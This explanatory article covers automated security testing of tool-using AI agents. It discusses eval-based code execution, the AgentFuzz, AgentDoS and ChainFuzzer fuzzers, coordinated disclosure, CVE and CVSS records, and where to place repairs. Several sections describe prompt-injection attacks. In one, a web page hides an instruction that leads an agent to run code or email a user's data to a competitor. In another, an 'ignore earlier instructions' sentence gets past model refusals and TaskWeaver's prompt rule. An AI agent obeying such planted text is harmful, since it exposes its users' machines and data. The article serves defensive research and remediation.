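# From automated security testing to fixes in tool-using AI agents

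## Tool-using agents, fuzzing and the steps from finding to fix

A tool-using AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, step by step. A tool is a function that does something such as run code, query a database, read a file or send an email. Developers often build agents on a framework, a software library such as LangChain or Semantic Kernel that supplies the connecting code. Much of the text that agents act on comes from strangers, so security researchers now test agents roughly as they test browsers and file readers, with automated programs that generate inputs and check for faults.

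A flaw found by such a test remains a risk until someone fixes it and the people who run the software install the fix. Ordinary software has established steps for getting from the finding to an installed fix. Agents complicate several of these steps, mostly because they depend on a language model, which may respond differently to the same input each time.

### The agent loop

*Make Agent Defeat Agent*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, explains the workflow with the example of a user asking an agent to calculate 1+1. The agent adds the request to its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and describes the format for the model's reply, and sends the combined text to the model. The model returns a structured message, `{"tool": "calc", "param": "1+1"}`, which names a tool and gives its argument. Ordinary program code then reads the message, finds the function called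 `calc`, runs it on the string "1+1" and gets 2.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, Claude only produces requests to use tools, and either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry them out. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide divides the same exchange into five steps: the application sends the model a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes the code, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls, in which case the loop repeats. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) describe an eight-stage loop that includes planning before the action and reflection after it, but they note that simple tool-calling agents skip both.

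An agent affects the outside world only when ordinary code acts on a string from a model.

### A calculator that runs anything

The quickest way to write `calc` in Python is to pass its argument to `eval`, a built-in function that evaluates a string as a Python expression, so `eval("1+1")` returns 2. But `eval` accepts any Python expression, including ones that load other modules, read files or start programs. If a user asks the agent to "calculate" such an expression, the model may well copy it unchanged into the argument, and `calc` will then run it.

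MITRE's *CWE-95*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weakness types, describes nearly the same bug in a program without AI. A short script asks for a list of numbers, passes the input to `eval` and adds the numbers up. A malicious user can type an expression that deletes every file in the current directory. The entry's fix splits the input at the commas and converts each piece to an integer, so anything that isn't a number raises an error and none of the input runs as code.

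For the calculator, the equivalent fix is an evaluator that handles only arithmetic. It accepts digits, a decimal point, the four operators and brackets, and rejects everything else, so an attacker cannot use it to name a file or call a function. The evaluator still needs limits on length and nesting, because a huge expression can exhaust memory. MITRE raises the same problem with `ast.literal_eval`, a Python function that programmers often recommend as the safe substitute for `eval`.

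MITRE advises against relying only on filtering out dangerous strings to make `eval` safe, because a list of forbidden inputs will probably miss at least one. Removing Python's built-in functions before calling `eval` doesn't work either, because the executed code can still reach them, according to the tutorial site Real Python. Python Security, an online guide, advises running Python in an external sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can access) and never trying to build one in Python itself.

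LangChain had a real case of this bug in LLMMathChain, its component for answering maths questions. In versions up to 0.0.131, the component let an attacker run arbitrary code through `exec`, a close relative of `eval`, according to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023). By version 0.0.245 it was using a numerical library, numexpr, to evaluate expressions. But numexpr's own evaluation function called `eval` internally without properly cleaning its input, as Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains, which gave the component a second code-execution flaw. The patch listed in GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) came with version 0.0.308, which made numexpr an optional dependency. A developer who uses a library's evaluator needs to check that it can only do arithmetic, including in any code it calls internally.

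In security engineering, a source is where untrusted data enters a program (here, the user's prompt), and a sink is a dangerous operation that the data must not reach unchecked (here, `eval`). A taint-style vulnerability lets data travel from a source to a sink without adequate checking, or sanitisation. In an agent, the data passes through the model, whose output deserves no more trust than its input, though developers are tempted to treat it as their own program's data. A well-formed tool call can still carry hostile data. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls conform to the developer's declared format, but if the format asks for a string, a hostile string conforms too.

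### Prompt injection

So far the attacker has been the user. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines direct prompt injection as an adversary putting malicious instructions into the prompt itself. In indirect prompt injection, the adversary puts the instructions in content the agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a file in a code repository. The instructions can also arrive in a reply from an outside tool, including a tool the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

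Suppose the calculator agent also has a web browser, and an honest user asks it to add up the prices on a supplier's page. The supplier has hidden a sentence on that page telling any AI that reads it to calculate a "checksum", which is really a Python expression that copies the user's files. If the model follows the instruction and `calc` still uses `eval`, the supplier can run code on the user's machine without interacting with the agent directly. The source is now the web page, but the sink hasn't changed.

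Replacing `eval` closes that route. But if the agent has an email tool, a hidden instruction could still lead it to email the user's price list to a competitor, with every function working as its programmer intended.

### Fuzzing an agent

Fuzzing is automated testing that generates and varies inputs to find ones that trigger a fault. The fuzzer starts from one or more seeds, which are usually valid inputs. It repeatedly mutates a seed, runs the program on the result and uses an oracle, an automatic check, to decide whether the test triggered a flaw. A black-box fuzzer gets no other information about the run. A greybox fuzzer also records partial information about each run, typically which branches of the code the program executed, and uses it to choose what to mutate next. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the pool of seeds. A directed fuzzer tries to reach a particular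 line of code, such as the call to `eval`, and prioritizes seeds that come closer to it.

For the calculator, a seed might be a request to evaluate 3 * (4 + 5). The feedback shows that the model called `calc` and that the argument reached `eval`. The fuzzer then replaces the expression with the harmless code `print(1)`, and an oracle attached to `eval` checks whether it arrived as code. If it did, the prompt is a proof of concept, a reproducible input that demonstrates the flaw.

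Each part of the loop needs some redesign when the input is natural language. Traditional mutations flip bits or splice bytes, which turns a sentence into noise that a model does not act on. Fuzzers for agents therefore use a language model to write the seeds and rewrite them at the level of meaning. Liu and colleagues' AgentFuzz has one mutator that steers the model towards a particular tool and another that adjusts the data inside the request.

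Feedback from code branches is also much less useful. Zhang and colleagues observe that an agent can execute the same surrounding code whether it reads a file or overwrites one, so they record the sequence of tools that the agent calls and treat a new sequence as a sign of new behaviour.

The oracle depends on what the tester is looking for. For a code flaw, it can be a mechanical check of whether the test string reached the sink. For an attack that misuses a working tool, the tester has to specify the forbidden outcome beforehand, such as the secret file leaving the machine or the email going to the attacker's address, and check for that. The test will miss any outcome that nobody thought to specify.

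Tool-using agents are also nondeterministic. The same request for a sum may produce a call to `calc` on one run and a direct answer on the next. Liu and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 0 to get consistent outputs. This reduces the variation but doesn't reliably eliminate it, and a deployed product may use a different temperature. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an input is harmless.

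### From a finding to an installed fix

A fuzzer's output is a prompt and a claim that something went wrong. Seven steps separate it from a user who is safe:

1. Reproduce. The maintainers run the proof of concept themselves. For an agent they need the name and version of the model and its settings as well as the version of the software, since a change of model can make a working attack fail or a failed one work.
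2. Triage. They decide whether the behaviour is a security flaw, who could exploit it and how urgent it is. A model that passes on `print(1)` may refuse an openly malicious command, as Liu and colleagues warn, so a proof of concept does not by itself establish that an attacker can do damage. Maintainers may also reply that running code is what the tool is for.
3. Locate the cause. The oracle shows where the flaw surfaced. The mistake may lie several functions earlier, or in a library, as it did with numexpr.
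4. Repair. The maintainers change the code, the permissions, the model's training or some mixture of these.
5. Retest. They run the original proof of concept again, then variants of it, then ordinary requests to make sure that the calculator can still add.
6. Release. They publish a version that contains the repair.
7. Install. Everyone who runs the old version replaces it. For a hosted service the provider does this for all its users at once, while an open-source library depends on thousands of separate decisions.

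### Disclosure, identifiers and severity scores

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the maintainers time to fix it before anyone publishes the details. The two sides usually agree on a deadline, often 90 days. The delay keeps attackers from learning of the flaw before it is fixed, and the deadline stops an unresponsive maintainer from leaving users exposed indefinitely. Disclosure is harder for open-source projects because the code for the fix is public, and a careful reader can work out the flaw from it.

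The maintainers or the operators of a vulnerability database publish a security advisory, which describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and tells users what to do. Most advisories carry a CVE identifier, a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue that gives everyone the same name for the flaw. CVE numbers individual flaws, whereas CWE, the catalogue with the `eval` example, classifies types of weakness. A flaw can have a CVE identifier even if no fix exists or the maintainers disagree with the report.

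The first LangChain flaw has a typical public record. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) links to two public issues on the project's site, a pull request (a proposed change to the code) and entries for the same flaw in other databases. The entries disagree about which versions are affected. CIRCL's *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023), a copy of GitHub's advisory kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 0.0.131 as the last affected version. Safety, a commercial vulnerability database, lists 0.0.142 as the version that fixed the flaw. If Safety is right, a scanner that relies on the CIRCL entry would miss the flaw in any release from 0.0.132 to 0.0.141.

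Severity has its own standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and counts 9.0 and above as critical. The LangChain flaw scored 9.8. Intruder's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) gives the string of ratings behind the number. An attacker can reach the flaw over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no action by another user, and the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high in each case. CVSS 3.1 assigns a weight to every rating. For this flaw:

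- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89
- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

The sum is 9.76, which the standard rounds up to 9.8. The base score describes a flaw in general and doesn't account for how a particular company has deployed the component. It also has no term for the chance that a model goes along with the attack, which is a weakness when scoring agents. An assessor can rate the attack's complexity as high, but this allows only a single, coarse adjustment.

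### Flaws in code and flaws in the model's response

The two attacks by the dishonest supplier need different kinds of repair. The `eval` bug is a flaw in code, so a developer can remove it and then add a regression test, an automatic check that feeds the old attack to the calculator whenever someone changes the program. The test can bypass the model and send the hostile string directly to `calc`, and it either passes or fails.

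The email attack works because the model receives the user's request and the supplier's page as one stream of text, and no parser can identify with certainty which sentences the model should obey. Developers can train a model to ignore suspicious instructions, and Zhang and colleagues describe a widely used coding agent that refuses many of them. But more training can only lower the rate at which a model obeys such instructions. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions, or pass@k, the success rate given k attempts.

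An attack that rarely works on a single try is still likely to succeed if repeated often enough. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63%. For the same reason, a repaired agent that resists an attack in all 100 retests could still have a true failure rate of nearly 3%. These calculations assume a fixed attack, but a real attacker rewrites the text after each failure.

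The kind of flaw doesn't dictate the kind of repair, though, and developers can choose the wrong one. If they use a system prompt to forbid the model from sending code to the calculator, `eval` stays in place and an attack can still succeed some of the time, whereas removing `eval` would eliminate the flaw. Using code to limit a weakness in the model is more promising. If the email tool's own code accepts only addresses the user has approved, a message to an unapproved competitor fails every time, whatever the model writes. The model is still as easy to manipulate as before, and an attacker can still try to misuse an approved address.

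## AgentFuzz: 34 flaws found in open-source agents

AgentFuzz searches whole applications for bugs like the calculator's, in which a user's text passes through the model into a dangerous function. Liu and colleagues, of Fudan University and the University of California, Davis, presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They assume an attacker who can type prompts into the agent, so they don't test for indirect prompt injection.

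### Writing, ranking and changing prompts

AgentFuzz needs the agent's source code and a list of sinks, which the team wrote by hand. The list covers `eval`, `exec`, and functions that run operating-system commands, query databases, render templates or fetch web addresses. A static analysis tool, which reads code without running it, finds every place where the agent calls one of them (a call site). It then traces back from each function to its caller until it finds no more callers. The result is a call chain such as `calculator → eval`.

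In the first phase, a language model reads the names in the chain, infers what the component does and writes a request that should make the agent use it. Developers tend to give classes and functions descriptive names, and the agent's own model uses the same names to pick a tool.

The second phase decides which prompt to work on next. AgentFuzz runs each seed, records which functions the agent executed and calculates a score:

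F = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1/x) − P

S is a score from 0 to 10 that a language model gives for how closely the executed functions match the target chain in meaning. x is the shortest distance from any of those functions to the sink, in steps through the program. P is a penalty of 0.2 for each time the fuzzer has already picked this seed and 0.1 for each time it has picked this call chain. The penalty stops the fuzzer from working on one prompt forever.

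With these weights, meaning counts for far more than distance, since S can reach 10 while 1/x is at most 1 for any sink at least a step away. That seems right for agents, which often look up their tools at run time. Static analysis then can't determine how far away the sink is, so AgentFuzz treats the distance as infinite. Liu and colleagues chose the weights by trying AgentFuzz on some of the applications they later tested, which may inflate the results a little.

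In the third phase, a language model picks one of two mutators to change the chosen prompt. The functionality mutator rewrites the request if the agent used the wrong tool, and keeps a history of earlier attempts to avoid repeating them. The argument mutator adjusts the data in the request if the agent used the right tool but a condition in the code kept the data from reaching the sink. It passes the conditions to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying them, and writes the solution back into the prompt.

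### The document-search example

One flaw, which the developers have since patched, was in an agent with three search tools. The first searches a document store, the second searches the web, and the third, `ElasticsearchPermissionCheck`, searches the document store with a permission check. If the string passed to this third tool contains a marker word, the tool splits the string at a colon and passes the part after the colon to `eval`.

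The static analysis traces calls back from `eval` only as far as the search function, because no line of the program calls this tool by name. A scanner that requires an unbroken chain from the web interface to `eval` would miss the flaw. AgentFuzz needs only the names in the partial chain, which suggest a request to search documents with a permission check.

Suppose an early prompt is a request for a document search that doesn't mention permissions, so the agent calls the plain document search. The fuzzer can't compute a distance for this prompt or for one that triggers a web search, so it can't use distance to rank them. But this prompt is much closer to the target in meaning, so the fuzzer works on it first. The functionality mutator then adds the permission check to the request, and the agent picks the vulnerable tool.

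The search string still lacks the marker, so the code never reaches `eval`. The solver works out what the string must contain. The argument mutator then finds the words to change in the prompt by looking for the longest run of characters that the prompt and the tool's argument share. This relies on the model copying the user's data into its tool call unchanged, and that copying also makes the flaw exploitable.

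From there the test ends as it did for the calculator, with a harmless print command arriving at `eval` as code.

### The test on 20 agents

The team tested 20 open-source agents with web interfaces, each with more than 1,000 GitHub stars. AgentFuzz and the agents all used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The fuzzer had up to five minutes for each of the agents' 828 sink call sites. It reported 34 flaws in 14 agents, and the team confirmed all 34 by hand.

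The whole run took 69 CPU hours. It used an average of 0.69 million tokens (the word fragments that providers bill by) per agent, which cost at most $6.90 at January 2025 prices. Five minutes for each of the 828 call sites also comes to 69 hours, so nearly all of the time must have been spent on call sites where the fuzzer found nothing.

With both mutators switched off, AgentFuzz still found 25 of the 34 flaws using only its initial seed prompts. It found 19 when the team kept the mutators but replaced the purpose-written seeds with stock attack prompts. So a language model that reads function names and writes one sensible request per chain can find most of the flaws, at least on these agents.

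### False reports

The team compared AgentFuzz with LLMSmith, which another group presented in 2024. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes LLMSmith as a static tool that scans source code for flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. It reports a chain of calls from a user-facing function to a sink as a vulnerability. On the same 20 agents, LLMSmith produced 10 true reports and 332 false ones. AgentFuzz also found all 10 real flaws.

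Liu and colleagues traced the false reports to a few causes. In some cases the user had no control over the data that reached the sink. LLMSmith also links functions by matching their names as strings, so it connects some that never call each other. And it doesn't recognise the checks that developers wrote to restrict a sink's input.

Of the 25 known flaws LLMSmith missed, nine involved tools that the agent looks up at run time. The other 16 involved sinks that weren't on LLMSmith's list, which contains only `eval`, `exec` and `subprocess.run`. AgentFuzz's lead on those 16 has little to do with fuzzing, since anyone could add sinks to the list. A longer list would probably also produce more false reports.

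A static analysis report doesn't come with a proof of concept, so for each one a maintainer has to read the code, work out whether a user's text can reach the sink, and try to write a prompt that gets it there. At half an hour per report, which is a guess and probably a low one, LLMSmith's 342 reports would take 171 hours to check, or about 17 hours per real flaw. A maintainer who finds that the first 30 reports are wrong may well stop before reaching a real flaw.

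AgentFuzz shifts most of this work to the finder. It reports a flaw only after its test string reaches the sink, and it includes the prompt that sent it there. The perfect score still depends on the team's own judgement of what counts as a vulnerability, and a maintainer could disagree.

LLMSmith's approach can also work well if researchers check its output before sending anything. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) summarises what appears to be an early version of the LLMSmith study, which found 13 flaws in six frameworks and vulnerabilities in 17 of 51 applications.

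### Call sites that looked safe

A fuzzer with no false reports can still miss many flaws. Researchers usually check for this by running the fuzzer on software with known flaws, but Liu and colleagues couldn't find enough published proofs of concept for agents. Instead, they randomly picked 83 call sites that AgentFuzz had judged safe and read the code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) now provides a benchmark of 116 vulnerabilities in software that uses language models, intended for testing automatic repair.

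At 78 of them, a user's prompt couldn't control what reached the sink. At another four, the developers had strictly filtered the input. Bisheng, for example, uses regular expressions (patterns that a string must match) to allow only certain numeric values into one of its `eval` calls. Yet Bisheng accounts for seven of the 34 flaws, more than any other agent tested, so its developers evidently could write a strict check but hadn't put one everywhere.

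The last call site, in the coding agent Devika, was vulnerable. The first message stores the hostile text, which reaches the sink only on a second message in the same chat. Security researchers call this a second-order flaw. AgentFuzz evaluates each prompt separately, so it can't detect such flaws, and the team left them to future work.

Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97% of the flaws, but this counts only known flaws, of which it found 34 out of 35. The one it missed is presumably the one in Devika. One miss in a sample of 83 would mean about ten misses among the roughly 800 call sites where the fuzzer found nothing. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case, and the true number could be one or 50. If it's ten, AgentFuzz found a little over three quarters of the flaws, which would still be good for a few dollars per agent.

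### Safety rules written as prompts

A print command does no harm, so the team then tried to exploit each flaw with a hostile payload. All 34 attempts worked. Fourteen required adding a simple prompt injection, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and five required escaping restrictions on what the executed code could do.

The 14 cases are all of the same general sort:

| Type of flaw | Found | Needed prompt injection |
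|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 13 | 9 |
| Operating-system command injection | 5 | 3 |
| Template injection | 2 | 2 |
| Server-side request forgery | 10 | 0 |
| SQL (database query) injection | 4 | 0 |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses, often on an internal network that outsiders can't reach. The model receives what looks like a request to open a web page. A hostile database query can look like ordinary work too. The model refused only when the payload was recognisably an attack, and then one extra sentence was usually enough to get past the refusal.

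Developers of ordinary software typically guard a dangerous function with code that admits only approved input, but Liu and colleagues observe that agent developers tend to write the rule into the prompt, even where a check in code would do. For example, the prompt in TaskWeaver, an agent framework that Microsoft maintains, instructed the model to reject requests with "potential security risks". The researchers got past this rule with a prompt injection and then also escaped the restrictions on the code.

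The evidence that this is a general habit is fairly thin. The team doesn't count how many of the 20 agents rely on such rules, and some of the 14 cases may reflect GPT-4o's training to refuse rather than a developer's rule. But individual cases are convincing. In one popular agent, a component takes any text between square brackets in the model's reply and passes it to `eval`. If the component only expects a list of plain values, a parser that accepts nothing else would remove the flaw.

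Prompt rules are quick to write, and they can cover tools whose inputs are hard to filter. A tool built to run arbitrary Python, for example, has no short list of acceptable inputs for a filter to enforce. That tool needs a sandbox, and the model's refusal is at best an extra layer of protection. A calculator needs only numbers and arithmetic operations, so its code can reject everything else.

### What happened to the reports

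The team contacted the developers by email and GitHub issues, and explained the cause of each flaw, how an attacker could exploit it and how to fix it. Their general advice is to replace the dangerous function if the tool can do without it, to isolate it if the tool can't, and to sanitise its input if isolation would take too many resources.

The AgentFuzz paper gives the example of replacing `eval` with `numexpr.evaluate` in a calculator. LangChain's second code-execution flaw came from the same switch, so a developer who follows this advice should check how the installed version of numexpr treats its input.

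Isolation can also leave gaps. Some developers ran their code tool in a Docker container, a common type of sandbox, but left dangerous calls in the code that parses the model's output, which runs outside the container. Even an attacker confined to the container may find the agent's API key there and use it to run up a bill with the model provider.

In Liu and colleagues' list of individual flaws, 23 have CVE identifiers and 11 are still waiting for one. The paper's abstract, conclusion and table of results also give 23 identifiers, but its paragraph on disclosure gives 27. The Fudan lab's own page still gave 23 in December 2025. These counts don't show how many flaws were fixed. Some developers were still working on fixes when the team submitted the paper, and the team doesn't report how many finished.

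The team also masked some digits of each CVE number to protect users, which makes the repairs hard to follow. A request-forgery flaw in AutoGPT, listed as `CVE-2025-2**03`, is fairly easy to match to CVE-2025-22603, which fits the product, the type of flaw and the visible digits.

AutoGPT is a platform on which users build agents out of blocks, one of which sends web requests. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-22603* (2025), this block didn't restrict addresses in IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses. *SSRF of AutoGPT*, a public write-up, demonstrates the flaw with a workflow in which a model extracts web addresses from the user's text. The developers fixed the flaw in beta version 0.4.2. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-22603*, they extended the address check in `request.py` to reject forbidden IPv6 ranges as well as IPv4 ones. They filtered the input but kept the sink, which they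 could hardly have removed because the block exists to fetch addresses.

The same filter also failed to stop an attack called DNS rebinding, according to *CVE-2025-31490* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). AutoGPT looked up a site's numerical address to check it, then looked it up again to fetch the page. An attacker who controlled the site's entry in DNS, the internet's address directory, could supply a harmless address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second. The developers fixed this in version 0.6.1.

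Another gap became public in June 2026. IPv6 has a notation that wraps an IPv4 address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56663*, AutoGPT didn't unwrap such addresses before comparing them with its list, so an internal address in this notation passed the check. The list also lacked a range of special-use addresses. The fix came in version 0.6.52.

For sanitisation, Liu and colleagues give the example of an AutoGPT blacklist that keeps its web search off the internal network. The history of the web-request filter better illustrates MITRE's warning about such lists. Even a complete list would not have stopped DNS rebinding, because the program checked one address and fetched another. A more reliable fix would be to look up the address once and connect only to that address. The block should also run on a network with no route to internal machines, so that an internal address that got past the filter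 would be unreachable.

### AgentDoS: flaws without hostile code

Several members of the same team later looked for attacks that contain nothing recognisably hostile. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues present AgentDoS, a fuzzer for denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker make an agent use up its server's memory or disk until it stops responding. They tested 20 agents, including 13 from the AgentFuzz test, and found 36 flaws in 16 of the 20.

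The attack depends on when the agent frees the resource. For 17 of the flaws, the agent frees it after each request, so a single request has to exhaust it, for instance by loading the same huge page a thousand times. For five, the data stays in memory until the chat session ends, so an attacker can build it up message by message. For the remaining 14, the agent never deletes the data.

One agent in the last group limited the number of messages per session and stopped each download after 30 seconds, enough time for roughly 300 MB. But it kept the files after the session ended, so an attacker could open new sessions and download more. 34 such downloads would fill a 10 GB disk, the default size in the test, though a production server with a larger disk would take longer to fill.

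AgentDoS reuses much of AgentFuzz's design, but it also scores each prompt by how much memory or disk it consumes, and it sends prompts in one session or many, depending on how long the data stays. Even with AgentDoS's sinks and oracle, AgentFuzz found only 3 of the 38 known flaws, mostly because its prompts reached the right function without making it use enough resources.

AgentDoS also misses flaws. The team read the code at 103 call sites that it hadn't flagged and found two real ones. At that rate, it would have missed nearly 40 flaws across the study's 2,000 or so call sites, more than the 36 AgentDoS found, though this is again a very rough estimate.

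A safety rule in the prompt does little to stop these attacks, because downloading a file to summarise it is part of the agent's intended use. AutoGPT's code now limits each download to 100 MB and each task's working directory to 1 GB, and it deletes the directory when the task ends. Luo and colleagues call these measures effective but report no retest. The limits also don't cap total disk use across tasks, so ten tasks at once could still fill a 10 GB disk unless the server restricts how many run together.

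Limits also make the agent less useful. A literature review may need more papers than the quota allows, and developers told the team that they tend to keep everything because they can't easily predict which files an agent will need later. If the cap is on total disk use, an attacker can fill the disk to just below it and leave the next honest user to trigger the failure, so the maintainer's logs will point to the wrong person.

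By publication, 15 of the 36 flaws had CVE identifiers, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope or SuperAGI. Developers have to apply limits to each tool separately. For example, CVELogic, a site that collects vulnerability records, lists a flaw from February 2026 in the AutoGPT block that reads RSS news feeds. Before beta version 0.6.32, the block parsed any feed a user supplied, with no limit on time or resources.

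## ChainFuzzer: flaws that need several tools, and where to repair them

AgentFuzz looks for a prompt that sends hostile data into one dangerous tool. But agents often call several tools in a row, and data that comes in through a harmless tool can end up in a dangerous one. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, Sun Yat-sen University, March 2026) presents a fuzzer for these longer routes.

In ChainFuzzer's example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads one of the results, writes it to a file and executes the file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but if a stranger wrote the downloaded script, their code now runs on the user's machine. None of the four tools has an obvious bug like the calculator's `eval`, so it isn't clear which one the developer should change.

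### Working backward from the dangerous tool

ChainFuzzer reads the source code of an agent's tools and looks for the same kinds of sink as AgentFuzz does. It marks a tool as a sink tool only if the tool's inputs can influence what reaches the dangerous call, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't qualify.

It then looks for tools that could supply data to the sink tool. Two tools have a direct link if one returns something the other accepts, as when a search tool returns a web address and a download tool takes one. They have an indirect link if one stores content that the other later reads or runs. The file in the patch example is an indirect link because the execution tool receives only a path, not information about where the contents came from.

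These rules connect far too many tools, since almost anything that returns text can feed anything that accepts text. A language model reads each candidate chain and discards those that no realistic task would need, such as a document summariser followed by a tool that creates a database index. The team checked 200 of the surviving chains by hand and found every link correct in 183. They didn't measure how many real chains the filter discards. An attacker who types the prompts can ask for a sequence that makes no sense as a task, so some of the discarded chains may be exploitable.

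### Getting the agent to follow the chain

For each chain, a language model writes a step-by-step prompt meant to make the agent call the tools in the right order. On the 200-chain sample, the agent completed the chain in only 27.05% of runs with these first prompts. In the other runs, it skipped a step, chose a different tool, passed along the wrong value or stopped to ask for permission.

ChainFuzzer records each tool call in a run, with its arguments, result and any error. A language model compares this trace with the intended chain, identifies why they diverged and edits only the part of the prompt responsible. For example, if the execution tool failed because the file didn't exist, the model adds an instruction to write the file first. ChainFuzzer accepts a prompt once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row. These repairs raised the completion rate to 95.45%.

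That is a big help to a maintainer who has to reproduce the flaw, because nearly three in four attempts with the original prompts would have failed for reasons unrelated to security. But the finished prompt also spells out a workflow that real users may never request. This matters if the attack comes from a web page, whose author can't control what the user asks for, but not if the attacker is the user, who can write any prompt.

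### Confirming the effect

ChainFuzzer places its test data either in the user's request or in outside content that a tool reads. A separate oracle for each type of sink then decides whether the attack worked. The last two columns show how many flaws the team confirmed with each placement.

| Type of flaw | What the oracle requires | User's request | Outside content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection | Test data reaches the call that runs commands | 82 | 39 |
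| Code injection | Test data reaches the call that runs code, and the code has a visible effect | 53 | 26 |
| Server-side request forgery | The request goes to an internal or specially marked address | 44 | 53 |
| SQL injection | The query reaches the database and has a visible effect, such as extra rows | 29 | 16 |
| Template injection | The rendered output shows that the expression ran | 17 | 6 |

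The oracle for commands is the most lenient, since it checks only whether the data arrived. A third of the findings come from this oracle, and a maintainer could fairly reply that a command tool is meant to receive commands.

The model's refusals had hidden many flaws in the tools, so an agent that refuses an attack during a test may still have an unsafe tool.

### 365 flaws, but perhaps fewer bugs

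The team tested 20 popular open-source applications, including AutoGPT, LangChain and Langflow, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. ChainFuzzer found 199 sink tools among the applications' 998 tools, and 2,388 candidate chains. It produced reliable prompts for 2,213 of the chains and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these flaws, 302 need more than one tool, and a fuzzer that tests tools one at a time would probably miss them.

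The run took 68 hours and about 121 million tokens, or roughly 330,000 tokens per flaw. AgentFuzz used about 400,000 per flaw on a different set of agents, so the longer chains don't seem to have increased the number of tokens needed to find each flaw.

The 365 flaws end in at most 199 tools, so many of them share a sink. Wu and colleagues don't explain what makes two flaws distinct. A maintainer who fixes five chains by repairing one execution tool would probably count them as one bug, which would put the total below 200, still a lot for 20 applications.

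Unlike the AgentFuzz team, Wu and colleagues don't mention reporting any of the flaws to the developers. They list no CVE identifiers or fixes, and the link to their data is a placeholder. From the ChainFuzzer paper alone, an outsider can't check the findings, and a user of an affected application can't tell whether anyone has repaired it.

### Four places to repair the patch-finding agent

A developer who received the report on the patch-finding agent could break the chain at the point where the script enters, at the file that carries it, or at the tool that executes it. The developer could also restrict which tools the agent may combine.

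Developers could restrict the download tool, at the point of entry, to files from approved sites. The agent would then lose most of the web, including forum posts that may hold the only fix for an unusual bug. This would also add only limited safety, because popular code-hosting sites accept files from anyone. Accepting only files signed by the project's maintainers would be much safer, but then the agent could install little besides official releases. Neither rule covers a script that arrives by email or from a database.

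The file could carry a label recording where its contents came from, and the execution tool could refuse anything from the web. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar scheme, in which tools exchange structured objects or signed file handles marked with their type, their origin and the name of the tool that produced them. A later tool could use only the items declared for it. The agent could still search, download, read and summarise as before. But every tool that touches a file has to preserve the label, and a single shell command that copies the file could drop it.

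The model makes labelling even harder because it can read the downloaded script and write out a slightly different version. If that version counts as the model's own work, the attacker's code loses its label. But a coding agent can't run most of its own code if everything the model writes after reading a web page counts as untrusted.

The developer could make the repair at the execution tool by narrowing what it does. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing free-form commands with a fixed template and checked arguments. Here, the developer could replace the tool that executes any file with one that only applies patches to the project's source files. Fixes that come as installation scripts would then stop working. The narrower tool also only postpones the danger, because a hostile patch will run when the agent tests the patched program. Those tests need a sandbox without passwords, private files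 or network access, where some will fail because they depend on an online service. Even then, the user may later run the patched program outside the sandbox.

Finally, the developer could keep all four tools but require a person's approval before the agent executes anything after a download. This takes little work to build and doesn't affect tasks that only search or only run local code. For this task, though, the agent would have to ask every time, and the user would have to judge from a file name a script they wanted because they couldn't write it themselves. A rule about a particular sequence of tools can also miss a similar sequence, such as one that stores the script in a database instead of a file.

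The execution tool is the best place to start repairs. A sandbox there applies to every chain that ends in that tool, including chains nobody has found yet, and it works whatever the model does. An approval rule can then cover the few actions that have to happen outside the sandbox.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) argues that developers should repair vulnerabilities by putting security guidance in the tool descriptions that the model reads, because code patches tend to be ad hoc and incomplete and take a lot of expertise. AutoGPT's web filter, which needed repeated repairs, supports this criticism of patches. Descriptions are also easy to change, and good ones may well reduce the number of successful attacks. But like a rule in the system prompt, they influence only the model, and Wu and colleagues conclude that prompt wording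 isn't a reliable control for data that moves between tools.

### CodeRover-S: from a crash to a patch

Developers of ordinary software are also short of time for repairs. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023. In a 2021 study of its bugs, half took more than 5.3 days to fix and a tenth missed the 90-day disclosure deadline. In *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the repairs with CodeRover-S, an agent that writes patches from fuzzing reports.

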